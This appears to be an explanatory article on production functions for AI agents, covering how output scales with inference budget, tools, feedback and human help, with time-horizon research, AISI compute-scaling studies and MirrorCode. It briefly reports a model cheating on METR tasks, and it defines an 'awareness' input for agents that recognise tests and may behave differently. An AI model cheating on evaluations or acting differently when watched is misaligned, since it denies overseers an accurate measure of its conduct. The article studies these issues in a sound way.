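# Production functions for AI agents: how output depends on time, compute, tools, human collaboration and feedback quality

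## What a production function for an AI agent is

A production function gives the output a producer gets from each combination of inputs. Economists use them to describe farms, factories and whole countries. In a bakery, the inputs are bakers, ovens, flour and hours, and the output is loaves. With one oven, one baker might make 100 loaves a day, two bakers 160, and three bakers only 180 because they have to queue for the oven. A second oven would help three bakers a great deal but one baker only a little.

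An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser and seeing their results. It too turns inputs into output, and its production function has the same form:

Y = f(budget, tools, human help, feedback quality, awareness; model, task)

A production function for an AI agent gives its output, Y, as a function of time, compute, tools, human collaboration and feedback quality. The model and the task stay fixed while these inputs vary.

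### The inputs and their units

The inference budget is how much an agent may spend on a task while running, measured in tokens, hours or dollars. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge for them. Dollars are the best unit for comparing agents with people. A full budget covers more than the model's own tokens. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in a review of capability metrics that when an agent is optimising a program, the budget should also include the cost of running each experiment.

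An agent gets its tools through a harness, the software around the model that also provides memory, instructions and stopping rules. Tools have no natural unit, so researchers measure their effect by comparing the same model with and without a tool, or in two harnesses. Human help is measured in minutes of a person's time, priced at that person's wage. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts the time a user spends writing prompts and steering the agent over several turns as part of this input.

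Feedback comes from a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an attempt is good, such as unit tests, a scoring program or a human reviewer. One measure of its quality is the false positive rate, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt. A test suite that passes one in ten wrong programs has a false positive rate of 10 percent. The ideal case is oracle feedback, which correctly tells the agent whether its answer is right. Finally, awareness is the agent's recognition that it is in a test and not in real use, measured as a probability or as the share of runs in which the agent shows that recognition. It belongs in the function because an agent that recognises a test may work differently, so the measured output may not be what a customer would get.

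Other papers divide the inputs differently. One, by He and colleagues, uses Y = A · f(K, L, M), where K is computing hardware, L is human labour, M is tokens and the model is a multiplier, A. *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) adds two variables to the budget and the model: how the agent's work is divided into stages, and which information each stage gets.

In their experiment, agents attempted 40 software-repair tasks with ceilings of 12,000 and 24,000 tokens. Agents that went straight to work solved 59.6 percent at both ceilings. Agents that first had to write a plan, without seeing the problem they were to fix, solved 36.2 percent at the lower ceiling and 51.2 percent at the higher one. The first group used much less than either ceiling, so raising it did not help. Planning used about half of the smaller budget, and 46 percent of those runs hit the limit. An agent's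 budget curve, its score as a function of its inference budget with the other inputs held fixed, therefore applies only to one particular set-up. An agent may also spend less than the budget an evaluator allows.

### Returns, and two shapes of curve

The marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of an input. In the bakery, the second baker's marginal return is 60 loaves and the third's is 20. Returns that shrink like this are called diminishing returns. Elasticity is the percentage change in output for a one percent change in an input. If 10 percent more budget raises a score by 3 percent, the elasticity is 0.3.

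Log-linear curves and power laws are both common in work on budget curves. Each tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of points to the score on a log-linear curve, and multiplies the score by the same factor on a power law. The scores below are made up.

| Budget | Log-linear score | Gain per extra unit of budget | Power-law score | Gain per extra unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | – | 20 | – |
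| 10 | 40 | 2.2 | 40 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.22 | 80 | 0.44 |

The log-linear curve here is 20 + 20 · log₁₀(budget), and the power law is 20 · budget^0.30. Both show diminishing returns, but the elasticity stays at 0.30 along the power law and falls along the log-linear curve, from about 0.43 at a budget of 1 to 0.14 at a budget of 100. The curves give almost the same scores at budgets of 1 and 10, so an evaluator who measured only those budgets could not tell which curve applied, and extrapolating along the wrong one would give a badly wrong score at 1,000. If the score is a percentage, neither curve can hold indefinitely, because both eventually pass 100. METR notes that the shape varies between domains and that some tasks may show no consistent relationship.

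An evaluator can measure a production function by scoring one long run at successive points, or by launching separate runs with different limits. The two methods agree only if the agent does not plan around its limit. A person given a week starts a task differently from a person given a day, and the size of this effect is unclear, according to METR's review.

Inputs can also be substitutes, meaning that more of one makes up for less of the other. Advice and tokens are substitutes if, say, an agent reaches 50 percent success either with 100,000 tokens alone or with 20,000 tokens and ten minutes of an engineer's advice. Economists call the ease of this exchange the elasticity of substitution. An example from He and colleagues is an agent analysing financial markets, which can reason from what it remembers or look up the current price. If it relies too much on either, it uses more resources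 to reach the same answer.

Complements are inputs that raise each other's marginal return. If doubling the tokens adds 1 point, better tests add 2, and both together add 10, tokens and tests are complements. Zhang and colleagues found that planning and tokens were complements. When the planning agent could see the problem, planning lowered success by about 10 points relative to direct work at 12,000 tokens, but raised it by 29.6 points at 24,000. An evaluator who tested only the smaller budget would have dropped the planning stage. The sample is narrow, though, since 35 of the 40 tasks came from a single software project, Django.

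### What counts as output

The score is most often the probability of success, measured as the share of attempts that pass or the share of tasks solved. When success is a matter of degree, a continuous score fits better, such as how many times faster a program runs after the agent has worked on it. A buyer may care more about the value of the result minus the cost of getting it.

The choice of output measure can change the curve's shape, and even its direction. If the log-linear scores in the table are percentages of success, the budgets are in dollars, and a solved task is worth $100, then the expected value net of cost is $19 at a budget of $1, $30 at $10, and minus $40 at $100. The success rate keeps rising with budget, but net value peaks at about $9. For a task worth $10,000, it would peak at about $870. Two people can therefore read the same budget curve correctly and still disagree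 about whether more compute is worth buying.

Another problem with probability of success is that equal gains can differ in value, especially near 100 percent. METR points out that going from 95 to 100 percent reliability can be worth far more than going from 40 to 45. A person still has to check every run of a payroll program that works 45 percent of the time, but not of one that never fails. In a January note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) says some tasks are worth automating only at 98 percent reliability or higher.

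One remedy is to count nines of reliability, −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. On this scale 90 percent is one nine and 99 percent is two. Going from 40 to 45 percent adds about 0.04 of a nine, while going from 95 to 99.5 percent adds a whole one. If an agent starts at 50 percent and its error rate halves with every tenfold increase in budget, its success rate rises to 75 and then 87.5 percent, which looks like a flattening curve. Measured in nines, the same results are about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which form a straight line when plotted against tenfold increases in budget. Whether the agent is approaching a ceiling depends on what its user needs from it.

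### Why the model is the technology

In the bakery, flour is an input and the recipe is technology, because a better recipe changes how many loaves the same flour yields. For an AI agent, the model is the technology. Its developer pays to train it once and can then run any number of copies, so each new task adds to the tokens and human minutes used but not to the training cost. Someone with a task to finish today chooses an existing model and then decides how much to spend on running it.

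He and colleagues treat the model as a plain multiplier, so that a better one raises output by the same proportion at every budget. That is probably too simple, because a new model can also change how output grows with the budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that at larger budgets newer models gained mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, rather than by consistently getting more out of each token.

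Over a longer period, technology and inputs are harder to separate, because a developer can trade training compute for inference compute. Overtraining a small model uses more training compute but reduces the compute needed for each later run. Sampling many answers and keeping the best uses more inference compute but lets the developer train with less. Epoch AI, a research group, derives a production function from this trade. Let f(T, I) be the output from training compute T and inference compute I. The first assumption is that doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work, so f(T, I) = g(T) · I. The second is that a developer can cut training compute by a factor x and keep output the same by raising inference compute by a factor x^c, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c). Setting x equal to T in the second equation gives f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c), which by the first equation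 is a constant times I · T^c.

Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is exactly 1, a model with ten times the training compute does the same work with a tenth of the inference compute, and doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output. The two kinds of compute can be traded for each other only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. The first assumption concerns many copies working on many tasks, and does not imply that doubling the budget on one task doubles the score. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, doubling the budget ceiling for agents that went straight to work did not improve their scores.

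*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar form, C^γ · K, for the effective labour that AI supplies to research, where C is the models' capability and K is the inference compute that runs them. If γ were 2, doubling capability would increase effective labour as much as quadrupling inference compute. The value of γ is unknown, and there is almost no public data on what laboratories spend on inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a third kind of compute, experimental compute, which is the hardware on which researchers run their experiments. It may be a strong complement to research labour, in which case additional automated researchers would have to wait for hardware.

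### The time horizon

The best-known summary of what agents can produce is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers scored each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass threshold at human performance.

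For each agent separately they then fitted a logistic curve, which in its simplest form is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and fails most likely, with less weight given to each task from a large family of similar ones. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate: h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β). With h at 60 minutes and β at 0.86, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on 12-minute tasks and 20 percent of the time on 5-hour tasks. The 80 percent horizon is then a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, which is realistic because Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones. OpenAI's o3, in 2025, had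 a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 on the old one. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times; the other lengths were estimates. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

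The estimated trend in time horizons is more robust than the estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Horizons also depend on the shape of the curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that other reasonable shapes cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

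The definition of success can matter more than all of this. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

The time horizon describes only a small part of the production function. It measures task difficulty in human hours, not the time the agent works, which is usually several times shorter. Human help stays at zero, since no task involves going back and forth with a person. The agent's budget is harder to specify. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each run ends at a token and time limit, and that staff afterwards check whether the model had enough tokens. Kwa and colleagues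 likewise set limits high enough for success to level off. Deciding what is enough therefore means judging where a larger budget stops improving success, and that amount can differ for every model. It can also be small. In the 2025 data, more than 80 percent of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged.

If the curve has not flattened, the horizon depends on the budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) computes its horizons for cyberattack tasks at a fixed 2.5 million tokens, because without that cap recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours after a rerun of its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. Part of that increase may come from the second try rather than the extra tokens. METR's review describes an alternative, the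 expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a human and an agent given equal money make equal progress.

One view of the whole function is that output keeps rising with compute, well past the budgets evaluators usually allow. Another is that agents reach a ceiling early, while people keep improving with more time. A third is that the scarcest input limits output, so more compute achieves little when good feedback, human judgement or the right tools are missing.

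## The view that output keeps rising with compute

Researchers who hold this view treat a score at one fixed budget as a lower bound. An agent that has solved 40 percent of its tasks when the evaluator stops it at 2 million tokens could perhaps solve many more with 50 million. AISI, the most active proponent, describes an agent's capability as a curve over compute in *More compute, more capability*, and argues that a score taken while the curve is still rising understates what the agent can do. Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's first reasoning models, takes a similar position. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, he argued that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety. He wants evaluators to publish performance against compute, and developers to update their preparedness frameworks, the policies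 by which they manage severe risks from their models, to allow for users who spend heavily.

METR points out in its review of capability metrics that a single score at fixed spending is sufficient for most purposes if the curve of score against spending flattens early, but is less useful if the score is still rising at high spending. Until late 2025, many curves did flatten early. Agents lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks, so spending more usually did little to raise their scores.

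AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports a change in models from November 2025 onwards, which made productive use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. AISI and Irregular, a security company, each ran some of their private cyberattack tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget (a log-linear curve), and agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after passing 10 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

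### A test on seven benchmarks

Cyberattack tasks might be a special case, since an agent usually knows at once whether it has broken in. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which extends the test to software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. It covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

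The main experiment tested six of the models: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They attempted 86 command-line tasks from TerminalBench, 100 software-engineering tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, 12 problems from FrontierMath, 100 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 100 difficult clinical conversations from HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues added data that AISI already had on two cyber benchmarks. One consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must find a hidden string by defeating a system's security. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

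The budgets ran from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. A model cannot read 100 million tokens at once, so the harness used context compaction, in which the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier text whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. Agents in the main experiment could also submit up to 999 answers in a run. After each answer, the agent received a prompt to refine it or try something substantially different. The run ended early if a second model judged that the agent had given the same answer at least three times in a row. Each agent made ten runs at every task, five with feedback on whether each submission was right and five without.

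To draw a budget curve from these runs, McFadyen and colleagues recorded when each run first produced its best result. Let sᵢ be 1 if run i ever submitted a correct answer and 0 if it never did, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it had used by its first correct submission. Then

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs

S(t) is the share of runs that have submitted a correct answer within t tokens. Suppose one run succeeds at 200,000 tokens, a second at 3 million, a third at 8 million, and a fourth never does. S(t) is then 25 percent at 1 million tokens, 50 percent at 5 million and 75 percent at 10 million. HealthBench gives partial credit, so sᵢ is the run's highest score on that benchmark.

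The table shows how much S(t) rose, averaged over the six models, between the typical budget in published evaluations and the cap in this experiment. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
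| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks nearly flat in the fourth column and steep in the fifth because its budget rose by only 37 percent. HealthBench is flat, since 625 times the usual budget added only a third of a point. The FrontierMath gain is large but uncertain, because there were only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

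These results seem to conflict with AISI's own post, which reports a gain of about 25 percent on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro between 1 and 10 million tokens. The difference is mostly because the paper measures gains from the top of each benchmark's usual token range, after most of the improvement has already happened. TerminalBench limits each task to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, which McFadyen and colleagues converted to roughly 1 to 7.3 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro evaluators allow 50 to 250 turns, or about 0.5 to 16 million tokens. The median TerminalBench limit is only 15 minutes, so the usual budget on most tasks is probably much closer to 1 million tokens than to 7.3 million, and the post's starting point is more realistic. AISI does not specify whether its 25 percent is in percentage points or relative to the starting score.

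Readers often cannot tell which part of the curve a published score comes from. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for evaluation settings on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

To decide whether a curve had flattened, they measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

They counted a curve as flat if g was below 1 point per tenfold increase, so the last doubling added less than 0.3 of a point. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models with capture-the-flag data were still improving at 50 million. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. The other two had flattened, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at a low level, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. On HealthBench,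 every model flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other three benchmarks were mixed. Without feedback, five of the six models had stopped improving on Humanity's Last Exam before the cap.

The view therefore fits command-line and cyber work well but clinical questions poorly. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that compute helps where an agent can search, revise and check its own work.

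### Reach, reliability and efficiency

Proponents also argue that evaluations with fixed budgets miss more of what models can do as models improve. Suppose an older model scores 20 percent at 1 million tokens and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, while a newer one scores 25 percent and gains 15. The newer model leads by 5 points at 1 million tokens and by 25 at 100 million, so an evaluator who stops at 1 million would report little progress.

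To explain such differences, McFadyen and colleagues split progress between models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on a task within the model's reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve such a task. The next table gives the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on a task of average difficulty, converted from the paper's regression coefficients.

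| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. Newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens and so hide an improvement in efficiency. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the efficiency estimate using only tasks that every model could solve, and found a similar pattern. FrontierMath had too few such tasks for this check.

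For a buyer, better efficiency makes the same work cheaper. Better reach makes some work possible for the first time, but often only for someone willing to pay for a long run. Better reliability means the buyer has to throw away fewer runs.

Half of the benchmarks support the claim that newer models gain more from additional budget. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models' scores rose more steeply with budget after their first successes. The other three benchmarks showed little or no such trend. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the suite.

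### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's explanation for the steady rise is that longer tasks need more tokens. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, AISI took the fewest tokens with which any agent had succeeded and compared them with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is a power law:

tokens needed = k · (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

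If a is 1, an agent needs twice as many tokens for a task that takes a person twice as long. If a is 0.7, it uses about 1.6 times as many. Each increase in the token budget lets agents complete some longer tasks, so the average score rises smoothly even though any single run either succeeds or fails. A fixed cap rules out the longest tasks first. For example, The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

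The law comes only from successful runs, so tasks that would have needed more than the cap are missing from the data. This probably makes long tasks seem to need fewer tokens than they do. AISI also gives round figures that do not fit its exponent: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so with the exponent a equal to 1, a week-long task should take 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. Even if the one-minute task took 100,000 tokens, the week-long task would take 240 million. An evaluator who used the round figures to plan a budget could easily set it ten times too high, or conclude that the test was unaffordable.

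The time horizon also rises with the token budget. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, increasing the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the frontier's 80 percent horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

A twentyfold increase in budget thus produced a sevenfold increase in the frontier horizon, an average elasticity of about 0.65. This is substantial but less than the power law would predict if a shortage of tokens were the only cause of failure. With an exponent of 1 or less, 20 times the tokens should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long, so agents must also be failing at long tasks for reasons that more tokens do not fix.

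The cap also affects the measured speed of progress. AISI had estimated that the frontier cyber horizon, measured with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. The estimate at the larger budget is probably less certain, because recent models fail so few tasks there.

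### A curve that cannot fall

S(t) can never go down. If an agent submits the right answer at 1 million tokens and replaces it with a wrong one at 2 million, the run still counts as a success at every later point, even though a customer would receive the wrong answer. The curve therefore doesn't show any harm that an agent does by working too long.

McFadyen and colleagues examined this by rescoring the runs without feedback, counting only the first submission or only the last, which they accept is arguably closer to real use. Scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where agents often found a good answer and then moved away from it. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents kept the right answer once they had it.

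They reply that the results on how best to spend a budget stayed the same under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best of several submissions also recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. This is a reasonable defence of the comparisons between ways of spending, but a weaker defence of the scores, because a customer would have to pay for the selecting model and accept its mistakes. The choice of scoring rule made no difference only on SWE-Bench Pro, where extra budget also added almost nothing.

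Much of the success in these curves comes from repeated submission. The best submission scored higher than the first by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10 on TerminalBench and 6 on FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents made many short attempts, and the gain beyond the usual budget was nearly twice as large when they learned whether each answer was right. Part of the HealthBench gain may be luck, because keeping the highest of several noisy scores raises the result even if the answers do not improve. A small language model graded the answers, and its scores typically differed from those of two stronger models by about 0.24 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

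Most agents also stopped producing new answers long before they used up their token budget. Only 5 to 6 percent of runs on FrontierMath and 2 to 4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam used the whole budget. Nearly all the other unsuccessful runs ended because the agent kept repeating itself. The exception was TerminalBench, where about a third of runs used the whole budget when agents had no feedback.

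These agents may have reached their ceiling, or the harness may have been too simple to get them past it. McFadyen and colleagues used a single basic harness and present their results as a conservative lower bound. That is a fair description of the experiment, but it makes the view that output keeps rising with compute hard to refute, because proponents can blame any plateau on the harness. Proponents need to specify in advance what would count as a ceiling. AISI has started to do this with "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing.

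*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares benchmark scores with the tokens used to reach them. It finds that scores level off past some number of tokens for models of every release period, although that number grows over time. A true plateau would contradict AISI's findings, but smaller gains per token would not, since a log-linear curve has them too. Both findings could hold if each generation of models has a ceiling and the next generation reaches its own at a larger budget. According to joelbkr's blog post on software tasks, *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, the score from a single attempt typically does plateau, even on a logarithmic time scale, while additional independent attempts keep raising the score.

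Even where the curve keeps rising, the extra success may not be worth its price. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten runs cost $2 each and one succeeds, so the cost per success is $20. If a larger budget raises the cost to $5 per run and five succeed, the cost per success falls to $10. If a still larger budget raises the cost to $20 per run and six succeed, the cost per success rises to about $33. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success fell and then rose in this way on their difficult tasks. Past the lowest point, most of the extra money goes to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or cannot solve the problem.

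### Budgets of a billion tokens and more

Since the spring of 2026, evaluators have tried much larger budgets. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original, read its documentation and check its own version against some of the tests. It solves the task only if its program passes every test, including hidden ones that make up about a third of the total. The benchmark has 25 programs, and Epoch AI believes the most complex would take a human engineer months to rebuild.

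Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $8,000 to $68,000 at $100 an hour. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they still count as failures under the strict rule that every test must pass. A single run on another task took 19 days and cost $2,600. The usual limit of $1 to $10 per task would have stopped both runs near the beginning.

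Opus 4.7 led the benchmark in June 2026 with 56 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's creators' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reported that every model still failed the most complex tasks despite the large budgets. Some models may also remember the original programs from training, though agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they seemed to remember.

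MirrorCode shows that agents can put a very large budget to use, but a score at a single cap does not show how much output rises with compute. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, while the original paper allowed 1 billion tokens on most tasks and set no time limit. Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores because the programs and programming languages also differ, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of the tenfold increase in tokens.

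OpenAI has measured how its models' success rate on a single research problem varies with compute. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. After checking the proof, OpenAI tested its models on the problem with different amounts of compute and published the success rates.

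This is close to an ideal case for Brown's argument because the output is a new mathematical result, not a score on an exercise with a known answer. But OpenAI chose the problem after a model had solved it, so the curve for this problem doesn't show what the same compute would achieve on one chosen beforehand. The success rate on such a problem might be zero at every amount of compute anyone has tried.

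*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids that bias by using a fixed list of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom selected the problems for difficulty and mathematical interest. Agents must write a proof that a computer can check, and they get one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and four other AIs solved none. Some agents may have found an argument but failed to formalize it, so the scores may understate their mathematical ability. The scores also cover only one budget. Testing a second budget of $3,000 a problem could cost up to $204,000 for each model.

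## The view that agents reach a ceiling sooner than people do

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, two researchers at METR, set out a different view in the spring of 2026. They think an agent can do some of a project's work very cheaply but cannot do the rest at any price. Its output therefore rises fast at small budgets and then stops rising, while people progress more slowly but continue to improve on their work. If they are right, the money for a very long agent run would often be better spent on paying people.

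*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a cheap robot that picks apples quickly, but only from the lower branches. Agents had started to beat human records on heavily studied problems, mostly with shallow changes. In March 2026, for example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent tune the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a combined improvement of 11 percent. Many were adjustments to numerical settings. The mathematician Terence Tao saw a similar pattern in Erdős's problems, where AI had helped solve about 50, mostly the easiest, and about 600 remained unsolved.

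Cunningham and Shetty's estimate of what agents could contribute to such a problem in March 2026 is loose, at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

### The apple-picking model

Suppose a company wants to make a program faster, and the program has a fixed number of possible improvements, all equally valuable. People can find any of them, but agents can find only a share L. The company spends xH on people, who find improvements at rate rH, and xA on agents, who find them at rate rA.

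If only people search, each small amount of spending finds the same proportion of the improvements that remain. The undone share therefore falls exponentially, as e^(−rH·xH). Agents speed up the search among the improvements they can reach, so the undone part of that group is L · e^(−rH·xH − rA·xA). Only people search the other group, which leaves (1 − L) · e^(−rH·xH). Together,

undone = L · e^(−rH·xH − rA·xA) + (1 − L) · e^(−rH·xH)

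The company should put each dollar where it finds more. The marginal return on agents is rA times the undone improvements they can reach, and the marginal return on people is rH times all the undone improvements. Setting the two equal and dividing both sides by e^(−rH·xH) gives

rA · L · e^(−rA·xA) = rH · [L · e^(−rA·xA) + 1 − L]

Spending on people has dropped out, so the switching point does not depend on how much the company spends on them. Solving for xA gives

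xA* = (1/rA) · ln[L · (rA − rH) / ((1 − L) · rH)]

If rA · L is greater than rH, the first dollar finds more improvements when spent on agents than on people. The company should then spend only on agents until it reaches xA*, and only on people after that. An agent that works twice as fast as people per dollar but can reach only 40 percent of the improvements fails this test, and the company should not use it at all.

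For example, if one unit of spending is $1 million, L = 0.5, rA = 10 and rH = 1, the expression inside the logarithm is 9. Dividing ln 9 by 10 gives 0.22, so the switch comes at $220,000. By then agents have found 89 percent of the improvements they can reach, or 44 percent of all improvements.

| Total spending | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone | Found by agents first, then people |
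|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| $220,000 | 20% | 44% | 44% |
| $500,000 | 39% | 50% | 58% |
| $690,000 | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| $1 million | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| $2 million | 86% | 50% | 91% |

The curves for people alone and agents alone cross at about $690,000, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. The best point to switch from agents to people comes much earlier, because agents make very slow progress on the last few improvements they can reach. People would need about $590,000 to find what agents find for $220,000, so using agents first saves about $370,000. The saving is the same on any larger project, since people continue at their usual rate after the switch.

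In this example, increasing the agent's reach saves more than increasing its speed. Doubling the speed raises the saving from $370,000 to about $490,000, and even an agent that cost nothing could save no more than $690,000. Increasing L from 0.5 to 0.75 at the original speed raises the saving to about $950,000. If the same holds for real projects, the gains in reach that McFadyen and colleagues found in newer models matter more to a buyer than the gains in efficiency.

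Cunningham and Shetty measure progress as [ln(1/undone)]^(1/β), where β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find, so that a fixed stock of improvements doesn't force human progress to end. This measure links their model to a standard economic model of research by Charles Jones. With people alone, progress is (rH·xH)^(1/β), which rises without limit and has a constant elasticity of 1/β. With agents alone, progress can never exceed [ln(1/(1 − L))]^(1/β).

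### Repeated runs and new generations

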